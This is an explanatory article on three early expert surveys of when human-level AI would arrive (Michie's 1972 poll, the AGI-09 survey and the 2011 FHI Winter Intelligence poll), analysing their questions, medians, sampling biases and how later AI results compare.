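# Early expert surveys on when human-level AI would arrive: Michie 1972, AGI-09 and the FHI Winter Intelligence poll

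## What a timeline survey measures, and Michie's poll of 1972

Human-level AI is a machine that matches the intellectual abilities of an adult human. Researchers have argued since the 1950s about when anyone will build one. No theory predicts the date, so some of them have run timeline surveys, which ask people who work in or near the field when they expect AI to reach a stated level. Before 2014 these surveys were rare. Donald Michie, who directed research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, polled 67 computer scientists in 1972. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2009, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled 35 people at a conference in Oxford in January 2011.

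A timeline survey records what a group of people believed when they answered it. How much more it shows depends heavily on whether they were asked for one date or several. Someone who answers "2050" to a plain "when?" might mean the most likely year, the year by which the machine is as likely as not to exist, or the year by which its absence would be a surprise, and these can be decades apart. Later surveyors therefore attached probabilities to the dates. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The gap between one person's 10% and 90% dates shows how unsure that person is, which a single date can't show.

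Those middle answers are medians, meaning half the group gave an earlier year and half a later one. The mean is a poor summary here because predictions can't sensibly be in the past but can be centuries ahead, so a few very late answers can raise it a lot. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000, and the mean 50% date was 2081, forty-one years after the median.

A median describes only the people who replied. If they differ from the people whose opinion was wanted, the result suffers from a selection effect. This can come from the choice of whom to invite or from the response rate, the share of those invited who answer. In the same survey, 65% of the people from the AGI conferences, members of a small community that wants to build general intelligence directly, replied, and their median 50% date was 2040. Of the hundred most-cited authors in AI, 29% replied, with a median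 of 2050. In the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, 26 of about 250 members replied, and the views of the rest are unknown. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and the pooled median was also 2040.

### Michie's question and the answers

Michie took his poll in 1972 and published it in *Nature* on 23 February 1973. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) is a six-page article that covers the poll in one graph and a few sentences near the end. The 67 respondents were British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field", meaning AI. Michie did not report how he picked them, how many people he approached or how many respondents came from each country, so readers cannot calculate a response rate or check for a selection effect.

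The rest of the article describes what these people had seen computers do. A checkers program played like a good county player. A chemistry program, DENDRAL, beat post-doctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of organic compound. A robot system at Edinburgh could stack rings on pegs, and one at Stanford could assemble a car's water pump, working blind. Michie thought that a complete "working model" of an intelligent system, able to plan, recover from its mistakes and learn from them at a primitive level, was not very far off. He treated how long it would then take to raise such a system to near-human performance as a separate question, and the poll was the closest the article came to answering it.

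The target was a computing system "exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", which Michie did not define further. In the article, he ranks a machine's errand to the tobacconist and back as much harder than the Apollo computer's trip to the Moon and back, because stairs, doors and weather are less predictable than orbits. Respondents who pictured a machine running that errand could have given quite different dates from those who pictured one reasoning at a desk.

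Michie printed the results as a graph, and later readers have had to turn it into numbers. Stuart, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, lists 63 answers, four fewer than the number of people polled:

| Years until human-level AI | Answers | Share of 63 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 20 | 16 | 25% | 17 |
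| 50 | 20 | 32% | 37 |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% | 63 |

Müller and Bostrom read the same graph as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 and label these figures as percentages, although they add up to only 62. The figures are almost certainly head counts too. Each differs from the one in the table by at most one, about as much as one would expect when people read points off a small printed graph.

The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, the date Grace (2015) gives in *Michie and overoptimism*. Seventeen people chose twenty years or less, and the 18th to 37th answers were all fifty years, including the 32nd, which is the middle of the 63. If all 67 people had answered, the median would have been the 34th answer, which would still have been fifty years even if the four missing people had all picked the shortest time or all picked the longest. Müller and Bostrom's reading of the graph gives the same median.

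It is less certain which views the fifty-year option covers, because the poll offered nothing between twenty and fifty years. A respondent who expected human-level AI in 2007, thirty-five years after the poll, had to choose one or the other, and Grace suggests that a number of people may have rounded up. If the twenty people who chose fifty years held views spread evenly between twenty and fifty, the group's median would be about 42 years, or 2014. If they all meant fifty, it would be 2022. Anyone who expected a longer wait had a separate option, so 2022 is better read as the late end of a range than as the group's forecast.

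The longest option, "more than fifty years", drew the largest group, 26 people, but it could stand for 2030 or for 2500, so nobody can calculate a mean from the answers. There also seems to have been no box for "never", so a respondent who thought the goal impossible had to choose the longest option or leave the question blank. This may have affected more than a few respondents. At AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and they did offer "never". Müller and Bostrom report that 50 of the 123 people who voted chose more than fifty years and another 50 chose never.

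Michie also asked each person for a single number of years, with no probability attached. Some of the 63 may have given the year by which they thought human-level AI was as likely as not, and others a year by which they felt nearly sure of it. Comparing the poll's median with the 50% dates of later surveys requires assuming that respondents meant "as likely as not", and nothing in the published account supports or contradicts that assumption.

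The same graph shows three more sets of dates. Michie had also asked how many years would pass before machine intelligence produced a significant industrial spin-off, before it contributed to the study of the brain, and before the study of the brain contributed to it. The article's text does not discuss these curves.

Michie also asked two questions about the consequences of machine intelligence. Most respondents thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. About half of those who replied called the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie reported these results only in words, without counts, so we can't tell how many people answered or whether those who expected human-level AI soonest were also the most worried.

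Michie conceded that an "objective basis is lacking at present" for predicting the field's progress and social effects. Until someone found one, a researcher could only collect samples of subjective opinion and suggest what more objective studies might look into.

### Who ran the poll, and why

Michie wrote of "an opinion poll taken last year" but did not name the pollster. So AI Impacts (2015), a research group that later catalogued the early surveys, wrote that it was unclear whether Michie had run the poll. It kept that wording when it last updated the page in December 2020.

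Archival research has since shown that the poll was Michie's own and dates from the second half of 1972. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, studied the papers of a meeting on the social implications of machine intelligence, which Michie organised with Rockefeller Foundation funding at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, from 11 to 15 June 1972. Ten men took part, among them the AI researchers John McCarthy, Cordell Green and Daniel Bobrow. Michie gave each participant two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He asked them to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty years, when there would be machines with "intelligence approximating that of adult humans" and when there would be significant industrial spin-off. He also asked whether human culture would atrophy, be "enhanced" or stay "unaffected", and about the risk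 of an ultimate "take-over". The *Nature* article has the same questions. According to Powell, the 67 computer scientists received the same survey on a later occasion.

The questionnaire also differs slightly from the published version. Its target was intelligence "approximating" that of adults, which is looser than the *Nature* caption's "at adult human level", so a reader who has only the caption may imagine a stricter test than the respondents saw. The two copies could have shown whether five days of discussion changed anyone's mind about the dates, but Powell reports no results from either day.

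*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) gives another mistaken account of the poll's origin, saying that Michie polled the participants of a lecture series at University College London. The respondents were computer scientists in two countries. The lectures were the source of Michie's article in *Nature*, which a note under its title says was based on lectures given at the college in November 1972. The mistake matters because a London lecture audience might have included students and curious outsiders, and its opinions would deserve less weight as expert judgment.

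It is less clear why Michie was collecting forecasts. Powell connects the Serbelloni meeting with a threat to Michie's funding. In 1972 the applied mathematician James Lighthill submitted a report on British AI research to the Science Research Council. It recommended moving money from building robots to industrial and biomedical uses, and it was especially critical of Michie's work. Michie expected the criticism. In February 1972 he wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it", and the *Nature* article cites the report, then still unpublished, as its first reference.

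Over the same period the plan for the meeting changed. In April 1971 Michie wanted to discuss "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher", and the draft themes were all dangers: lost jobs, damage to the human self-image, and military uses. By the time the group met, the title had become "social implications", and Green's write-up covered benefits and risks about equally. The participants signed a conclusion that the field needed more time to develop, and they did not call for action. Powell argues that they were disingenuous in saying it was too early to speculate, since they were speculating freely, and that they said it partly out of worry about money.

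The argument is persuasive about the meeting but only partly fits the poll. Michie asked about industrial spin-off and brain research, which were close to the areas Lighthill wanted to fund, and favourable answers would have helped a scientist defending his laboratory. But the link between Lighthill's report and these questions is inferred from the timing, and Powell says only that the report "might have influenced" Michie's priorities. The questions on atrophy and takeover came from the earlier, gloomier plan. The dates for human-level AI would have done little to promote the field, since only one of 63 respondents expected it within ten years. Grace and others have since cited those dates as evidence against the charge that early AI researchers were wildly over-optimistic.

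### The Delphi study of 1973

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) includes a table that, according to AI Impacts, appears to show the same data as Michie's poll. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of AI predictions lists the table as a survey by Firschein and Coles. Grace takes this entry to be an accidental duplicate of Michie's, in which case including both would count the same respondents twice.

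Firschein's team of four, from Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, ran its own study with a different method and different questions, and described it for engineers in IEEE Spectrum (1974). It was a Delphi study, a form of expert elicitation, which is a structured procedure for getting experts' judgments. Each expert fills in a questionnaire anonymously. The organisers then collate the answers and send the group's response to everyone, and each expert may revise their first answer. Forty-one AI experts took part over three rounds. In an ordinary poll like Michie's, respondents answer once and never learn what the others think.

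The experts estimated when specific products would arrive, such as a typewriter that takes dictation at normal speed, and were not asked to judge a general level of intelligence. They expected prototypes of an industrial robot with hand-eye coordination and an automatic medical diagnostician around 1980, a robot tutor that could teach nearly as well as a person in the early 1980s, and the typewriter by the mid-1980s. Powell finds that the study closely resembled Michie's survey, and Michie later made the study the only preliminary reading for a planned Edinburgh course. Both aimed to forecast by asking experts systematically, but their methods had little in common.

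The repeated rounds did not remove the weaknesses of expert opinion. Answering all three took about five hours, and some participants who disliked the approach replied half-heartedly. The organisers also asked people to rate their own expertise, intending to give more weight to those who knew most. But real experts tended to underrate themselves and novices to overrate themselves, so the ratings bunched around "moderately expert". The researchers tried to calibrate the responses with a technique borrowed from the Institute for the Future, but wrote in IEEE Spectrum that they saw no valid way round the problem.

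## The structured survey at the AGI-09 conference, 2009

Michie's respondents each gave a single number of years, so nobody can tell how sure they were. In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at AGI-09, the second conference on artificial general intelligence, to give several dates each, most of them tied to a stated probability. The researchers first described the results in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), an article in the transhumanist magazine h+. They published the full study, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), in the journal *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*.

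### The questionnaire and the respondents

The three researchers adapted their questionnaire from earlier expert elicitations, in particular one that Morgan, Adams and Keith published in 2006 on aerosol forcing, the amount by which tiny particles in the air warm or cool the planet. On both subjects, experts disagree and the data don't settle the matter. But scientists can start from measurements of aerosols already in the air, and nobody in 2009 had comparable measurements for the date of a future invention. The borrowed method could show the respondents' uncertainty, but it couldn't give them more evidence.

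The respondents dated four milestones:

- the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so convincingly that people take it for a person;
- problem-solving at the level of an American third-grader, a child of eight or nine;
- scientific research worthy of a Nobel Prize;
- superhuman intelligence, above the level of any person.

For each milestone, respondents gave a best guess and the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of reaching it. The questionnaire also asked for dates assuming AGI research received $100 billion a year. Other questions covered which technical approach was most likely to succeed, whether the first AGIs would have bodies, whether they would need quantum computers, and how likely they were to harm humanity. The researchers later emailed each person tailored follow-up questions, and 18 of the 21 replied, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues.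 The survey therefore includes respondents' reasons, which Michie's graph lacks.

Eleven of the 21 respondents were academics in AI or allied fields: six PhD students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. Three led research at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations. Two were researchers at large corporations, one was an administrator at a non-profit and one a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

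### The dates

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, restated the medians for three of the milestones in order to compare them with their own poll, whose respondents gave somewhat later dates:

| Milestone | 10% date | 50% date (best guess) | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade school work | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

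The 10% and 90% dates are 55 years apart for the Turing test and 80 years apart for Nobel-quality science. The 10% date for all three milestones is 2020, eleven years after the conference. Perhaps respondents thought that a single early breakthrough would bring all three at about the same time, or perhaps 2020 was a convenient round number.

The questionnaire did not ask for a 50% date, and later readers have used the best guess, in the middle column, in its place. But a best guess, like Michie's single number, can also mean the most likely year. For someone who thinks AI will probably come fairly soon but might take a century, that year is earlier than the 50% date, so anyone who answered that way made the column look more optimistic than it should. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) identifies one respondent, Participant 17, who seems to have meant something other than a 50% date. The remaining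 answers are consistent with 50% dates, but this is weak evidence, since any year between a person's 25% and 75% dates would be, and those two dates could be decades apart.

For superhuman intelligence, the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a median of 2045, the same as for Nobel-quality science, but the answers were deeply split. In a blog post also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), a reader of the magazine's chart counted nine people who answered "never" and eleven who expected superhuman AI by the end of the 2040s, which leaves one person with a later date. The median of 21 answers is the eleventh, so it was the latest of the eleven dates before 2050. If one of those eleven people had said "never" instead, the median would have moved past 2050.

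Respondents had less doubt about the Turing test, which 15 of the 21 expected a computer to pass by the 2040s. Even the most pessimistic gave at least a 10% chance that AI would reach some of the milestones within a few decades.

### Which milestone would come first

The respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would come last or at the same time as another milestone, but they disagreed on the order of the other three. This surprised Baum and colleagues, who had taken human development as a rough guide and thought machines might learn to hold a conversation long before they could do prize-winning science.

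Several respondents argued the reverse, that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test. One thought that a machine better than people at thinking would have to hide this to pass as one of them. Another said that the Turing test needed the same kinds of intelligence as Nobel-quality work, plus the ability to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third pointed out that human minds get bored, wander and care about sexual attraction, and that a machine would have to imitate all of this even though none of it helps with science.

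One respondent expected the third-grade milestone to come first, because better language processing might be enough to pass a third-grade exam without producing anything as intelligent as a third-grade child. If so, the early median of 2030 reflects how easy the exam is, and is weak evidence of when a machine would have a child's general abilities.

### Money, methods and harm

The prospect of $100 billion a year in funding changed respondents' estimated dates by only a few years. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, which money does not reliably produce, and many feared that funders would spend the money badly. Several thought so much money would slow the field down, since scholars would turn to administration and getting rich. Others recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded national programme that followed a single approach and failed.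 Several recommended modest grants to many groups with different approaches.

Goertzel and colleagues considered these views "very likely sincere", because the respondents were the people who stood to gain most from the money. That is a fair point, but members of a small field might also expect most of a vast budget to go to somebody else. Because of a typo in the question, some respondents also saw a figure of $1 billion instead of $100 billion, so the answers mix reactions to two different sums.

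The small effect is also hard to interpret because the survey cannot separate the view that money makes no difference from the view that funding matters a great deal but the last $90 billion would add little. One respondent, who recognised his own words in the magazine article, explained in an April 2010 blog post, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, that he found $100 billion excessive. He believed that a well-designed programme could almost certainly build human-level AI in ten years for $2 billion to $4 billion in total, and that the right people could do it for under $500 million.

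The questionnaire listed several approaches to AGI, including neural networks, probability theory, uncertain logic, evolutionary learning and large hand-coded stores of knowledge. Probability theory had the most support among these, but none of the more specific approaches had more than a few supporters. Most respondents preferred an integrative design, which combines several approaches in one system. A few thought robotics was the way to reach AGI fairly soon, and the others thought AGI could probably do without it.

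The researchers also asked respondents to estimate the probability that the outcome would be bad for humanity if the first AGI to pass the Turing test were built by an open-source project, the United States military, or a company seeking profit. The estimates varied widely. Four of the 21 respondents put the probability above 60% whoever built the system. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders, and the others disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Some worried mainly about the AI itself and others about what its owners would do with it.

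Respondents had considerable hopes as well as these fears. One predicted that within thirty years computers would be able to do virtually all the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers for pennies an hour, which would probably eliminate most decently paid jobs. Another imagined great wealth, good health and a long, early retirement for everyone. Since the respondents were attending a conference about building AGI, the high estimates of harm are hard to attribute to hostility from outsiders. But four people are too few to show how common such worries were, even among AGI researchers.

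### The sample and the conference chair

About 100 people attended the conference in Arlington, Virginia, on 6–9 March 2009, by Ben Goertzel's count in *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence* (2009), so the 21 respondents were about a fifth of those present. Müller and Bostrom list the response rate as unknown, so it is unclear whether the researchers approached 21 people or all 100. The magazine article calls the respondents "leading specialists", but they included six students and a patent attorney.

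A bigger problem is that people who think general intelligence is centuries away have little reason to attend a conference on how to build it. AI Impacts considers the attendees experts, but "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about timing, and *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) also treats AGI researchers as predisposed to predict early dates. A larger sample from the same conference would have reduced the effect of chance on the medians but not this bias.

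Respondents also gave their answers on paper under their own names, and one of the three people collecting them, Ben Goertzel, was running the event. The AGI-09 announcement lists him as conference chair and his company, Novamente, as a sponsor. He also co-edited the *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter, 2009). By 2013 he was chairman of the Artificial General Intelligence Society and general chair of the conference series, according to MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), and his CV of May 2021 describes him as the founder of the series. He had a clear interest in getting people to take AGI seriously, and a PhD student might have hesitated to tell him that the goal was hopeless. There is no sign that this happened on a large scale, and nine people did tell him that superhuman AI would never arrive.

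The magazine article concluded that the belief in human-level AGI "just around the corner" was no longer fringe, and that the results broadly agreed with earlier polls. A critic answered in *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* (2010) that the agreement was imaginary, because 82% of respondents at the AI@50 conference had put human-level AI more than fifty years away or ruled it out. The critic is right, since the AGI-09 group was far more optimistic. The critic did accept the article's other conclusion, that people should take the idea seriously, and the survey is better evidence for that. Twenty-one informed people are enough to show that a belief has serious adherents, though not that AI researchers in general share it.

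### The Turing test since 2009

Some of the forecasts can now be compared with events, but that requires deciding what counts as passing the Turing test. In Alan Turing's original game of 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which. The machine succeeds if the interrogator does no better than when a man is pretending to be a woman. Many later contests instead allowed five minutes of questions and required that interrogators identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that those numbers come from Turing's prediction about machines around the year 2000 and were not part of the test.

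The AGI-09 questionnaire did not specify a version of the Turing test. When some respondents asked, the researchers told them to think of a one-hour test, because chatbots might find ways to pass a five-minute one. Those who didn't ask may have imagined an easier test or a much harder one. The respondent who wrote the blog post had always assumed that the judges would know enough about psychiatry, the brain and AI to expose a machine quickly, whereas Turing said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines.

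Later readers disagree about what the researchers meant by the test. Müller and Bostrom write that Baum and colleagues assumed it captured all of human intelligent behaviour and nothing else. AI Impacts infers that they meant ordinary social conversation. The second reading fits better with the researchers' view that Nobel-quality science might take much longer. That view would make little sense if a machine that passed the test could already do everything a human can.

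Machines have passed the five-minute version of the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), nearly 500 people, some of them undergraduates and others paid volunteers recruited online, chatted by text with a human and an AI system at the same time and then chose which was the human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time, significantly more often than the real person. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, about as often as the real person, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Jones and Bergen first released these results in 2025, fifteen years before the AGI-09 group's median date.

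It is still unclear whether a model could pass as human for an hour. When the team repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, models could still pass, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, removed the time limit and got the opposite result. They ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo, and all but one of the interrogators identified the machine. The extra time may not explain this, because the two studies also differed in other ways. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model than GPT-4.5, and it was instructed to write formally, in no more than two sentences, which is an odd way for a student to chat. To measure the effect of time, someone would have to test the same model with the same instructions at both five minutes and an hour.

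Speech is harder for machines than text. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,968 human judgments of spoken dialogues, and none of the nine speech systems passed the Turing test. The AGI-09 wording, "carrying on a conversation", doesn't exclude speech, though most respondents probably had Turing's typed version in mind.

### School work and Nobel-quality science

Language models can now pass exams far harder than a third-grade one, so AI reached that milestone, at least as an exam, before the median date of 2030. Advances in language processing made this possible, much as one respondent had foreseen.

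Nobel-quality science is harder to judge because the prizes often come decades after the work and there is none for mathematics, where AI has had its most striking successes. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If solving one of them counts as equivalent to Nobel-winning work, AI reached the milestone nineteen years before the median date of 2045. A stricter judge could wait for a discovery in physics, chemistry or medicine, which would have to be confirmed by experiment.

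On these readings, all three milestones came earlier than the respondents had predicted. Critics had expected AGI enthusiasts to predict dates that were too early. Still, this is closer to one success than to three, because much the same technology, large language models, underlies all of them. Few respondents had backed that technology. Language models are neural networks, one of the specific approaches listed on the questionnaire, and most of the group had preferred to combine several approaches.

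Jones and Bergen's experiment gives some support to the respondents who thought imitating a person would be the harder task. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when its instructions gave it a human character to play, but 36% when they didn't. Bergen said the successful models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, not by showing how much they knew.

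## The poll at the Oxford Winter Intelligence conference, 2011

In January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) polled people at a conference the institute was hosting. Unlike the AGI-09 researchers, they asked directly for the date by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving, as well as the 10% and 90% dates.

The conference ran from 14 to 17 January and brought together experts and students from philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011*. The programme went beyond AI to include talks on collective intelligence and on how a society gains from its members' cognitive ability, according to a conference report quoted in *Videos from FHI’s Winter Intelligence Conference*, an online discussion thread. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky,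 a writer on AI risk, spoke about the foresight needed to make AI safe.

On the third day, 16 January, 35 people returned an anonymous printed form. The pollsters put the response rate at about 41%, which implies that about 85 people could have answered.

The form defined a human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as "one that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks". It listed scientific creativity, common sense and social skills among the abilities these tasks might need. This definition is much more explicit than Michie's "adult human level". It also allows a machine to qualify without being able to do physical work.

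Respondents had to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress. Their dates are therefore slightly earlier than they would have been without this assumption, because respondents did not have to allow for the chance of, say, a nuclear war that ended AI research.

### The dates

A quarter of the answers fall at or before the first quartile, and a quarter at or after the third:

| | Earliest | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Latest |
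|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% date | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% date | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* (2014) gives 2015 as the first quartile of the 10% dates, but 2015 was the earliest single answer. It also calls the event an "AGI impacts conference", the name of a different Oxford meeting held in December 2012.

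The respondents agreed much more closely on when HLMI might first become possible than on when it would be nearly certain. The middle half of the 10% dates spans ten years, compared with 150 years for the 90% dates.

The form also allowed people to answer "never". Two of the 35 implied that HLMI was impossible, and three put its eventual probability between 50% and 90%, so they had a 50% date but no 90% date. A mean has to leave out the "never" answers, which removes the most sceptical people, but a median can include them by counting "never" as later than every date.

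Very late dates cause a similar problem. One of the 33 people who gave a 50% date wrote 3050, which made the mean about 30 years later than if that person had written 2050. One of the 30 people who gave a 90% date wrote the year 10,000, which made the mean about 260 years later than an answer of 2150 would have. The medians would be the same if these two people had written 2100 and 2200, because those years are also later than the medians.

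Sandberg and Bostrom do not make quite clear how they treated the "never" answers. They describe the dates as those of the "remaining" respondents, which suggests that they left out all five doubters, but they also label the latest dates as the maximum "besides 'Never'", which suggests the opposite. This matters most for the 90% date. If they left the five out, counting them would move the median two or three places along the ordered list, to a year that could be later than 2150 but no later than 2250.

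With only 35 answers, the median also depends a good deal on chance. If the respondents were a random sample from a large population of experts, each would be as likely as not to give a 50% date earlier than the population's true median. The number who did so would vary like the number of heads in 35 coin tosses, with an average of 35 × 0.5 = 17.5 and a standard deviation of √(35 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.96. About 95% of the time, it would fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, between 11.7 and 23.3. *Confidence interval for a median and other quantiles* (Bland 2015) rounds both numbers up, so the 95% interval for the median runs from the 12th to the 24th answer, ordered from earliest to latest. Real Statistics' *Confidence Intervals for Order Statistics, Medians and Percentiles* works through a case with exactly 35 values and finds that these two ranks give a 95.6% interval.

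The pollsters did not publish the individual answers, but the first quartile is at about the 9th answer and the third at about the 27th, so the interval lies between 2040 and 2080. A random sample of this size could have placed the experts' median within those forty years, but could not have reliably narrowed it to 2050.

### Why the sample was not random

These 35 people had chosen to spend a long weekend discussing intelligence, so they were not a random sample of experts. AI Impacts expects them, like the AGI-09 attendees, to lean towards early dates.

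Most of the respondents did not work on AI. Eight gave their field as AI and robotics, eight as computer science and engineering, and six as philosophy. The other 13 came from business and from subjects including physics, literature and sustainable development. But they had thought about the subject, averaging 3.75 on a five-point scale of prior interest from "not at all" to "major research focus". That is close to the level labelled a minor research focus or sustained study.

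AI Impacts also says that the 41% response rate limits the bias from people not answering. It does to some extent, but about fifty attendees, more than half, returned no form, and their views are unknown.

The pollsters said that readers should take the results "with a large grain of salt", citing the small number of responses, the simple design and the limits of the questionnaire. They described the respondents as an "already self-selected group" and mentioned visiting groups whose members presumably held similar views. All the respondents had also spent two days at the same conference before they filled in the form. Shared views undermine the coin-toss calculation, which requires independent answers, as Penn State's *For A Median* sets out. Five colleagues who have argued about AI for years and reached the same conclusion provide less information than five strangers, so the real uncertainty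 is larger than the interval suggests.

Sandberg was blunter on his blog, writing as Anders3 (2011) in *When will we get our robot overlords?* that the study "doesn't prove anything in particular". He noted that it fitted the AGI-09 survey and an earlier one by Bruce Klein, and that people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model". If he is right, the agreement between these surveys is weak evidence for the dates, because all three may have reached much the same kind of person.

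The technical report describes the Oxford group as somewhat more pessimistic than the AGI-09 group. But two groups with identical views could have given different dates, because HLMI is a harder target than the Turing test or Nobel-quality science. It requires social skills and scientific creativity in the same machine.

### Who would build it, and what would follow

Respondents also divided 100% among the kinds of organisation that might build HLMI first. Industry, academia and the military or government got the largest shares, with no statistically significant difference between the three. Small groups and open-source projects generally got less. Suggestions under "other" included the finance industry and an accident in a project meant to produce narrow AI. One person said that government AI draws on industry and academia, which makes the categories hard to separate.

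Thirty-two people chose one of three answers to a question about how closely the first HLMI would resemble a human brain. Eight expected it to be extremely close to biology, as in whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain in software. Twelve expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and twelve expected a completely artificial one, as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird. If all three views were equally common among experts, a sample of 32 would be at least this uneven more than half the time, so the poll gives no reason to think any of them was the favourite.

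Even with hindsight it is hard to say which group was closest. The language models of the 2020s are loosely inspired by nerve cells, but they learn from more text than any person could read. One of the conference speakers, Moshe Looks of Google, had described something like this, suggesting that enormous data sets might lead to statistical forms of intelligence very different from the traditional view of AI.

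The question about consequences had five boxes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe", and respondents spread their probability across them. The two extremes got the most weight. Many individuals gave high probabilities to both, so the result was not just a split between optimists and pessimists. Whether Michie's respondents did the same can't be checked in his published results, which don't link each person's fear of a takeover to the benefits that person expected. One Oxford respondent added that extremely good and extremely bad consequences might arrive together, as great benefits that required extraordinary control.

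### Three correlations

The pollsters then checked whether answers to different questions went together. They had 17 variables, which they said made 120 pairs. (Seventeen variables make 136 pairs; sixteen make 120.) Testing that many pairs at the usual 5% threshold produces about six "significant" correlations by chance alone. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving about 0.0004. Three correlations survived:

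- People with later 10% dates gave more probability to a neutral outcome (0.8, where 1 is a perfect match).
- People who thought an open-source project more likely to get there first gave more probability to an extremely good outcome (0.64).
- People who favoured an "other" kind of developer gave more probability to a neutral outcome (0.66).

The correction makes it unlikely that all three correlations are flukes of multiple testing, but it does not rule out the influence of a few unusual respondents. Half the 10% dates lie between 2020 and 2030, and the latest is 2080. One or two people with very late dates and a strong belief in neutral outcomes could produce most of the 0.8 correlation, and the report includes no plot of individual answers that would rule this out. The correlation involving "other" developers could also depend on a few people, if only they gave that category much probability.

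With 35 people, a correlation also has to be above roughly 0.56 to pass such a strict threshold, so the poll would have missed most moderate relationships, and it probably overestimated the strength of those it did find.

The comparison between professions has the same weakness. The report found no significant differences between philosophers, AI researchers, computer scientists and the rest, and concluded that people's views "did not link strongly to their formal background". But with six philosophers and eight AI researchers, a test can detect only very large differences. The report also doesn't list the dates among the answers it compared, so it is unclear whether the eight AI researchers expected HLMI sooner than everyone else.

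### The Watson question

Respondents also estimated the probability that IBM's computer Watson would beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz full of puns and trivia. The result would be known within weeks. The median estimate was 64.5%, with answers from 30% to 90%. Watson won with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter, according to TV Insider's *On ‘Jeopardy!’ 15 Years Ago, IBM’s Supercomputer Watson Beat Ken Jennings*.

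The respondents already had some evidence, because Watson had beaten both men in a short practice round in front of the press on 13 January, three days before the poll (Associated Press, 2011). The players recorded the contest itself on 14 January but kept the result secret until the broadcasts in February. One respondent wrote, correctly, that Watson had already won, but the pollsters put this down to confusion with the practice round.

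The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5% chance of winning, and it won, but a single outcome is almost no evidence of calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 65% chance happen about 65% of the time. Watson's win is compatible with both the 30% answer and the 90% answer. Having 35 respondents doesn't help, since they were all forecasting the same event. Even if a perfectly calibrated group gave each of forty separate events a 65% chance, anywhere from 50% to 80% of them could easily happen.

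A good record on such questions would also be only indirect evidence about the HLMI dates. Watson had played practice games against former contestants, so its makers could count its wins, but there is no comparable record for HLMI because nobody has built it.

### Events that would mean HLMI within five years

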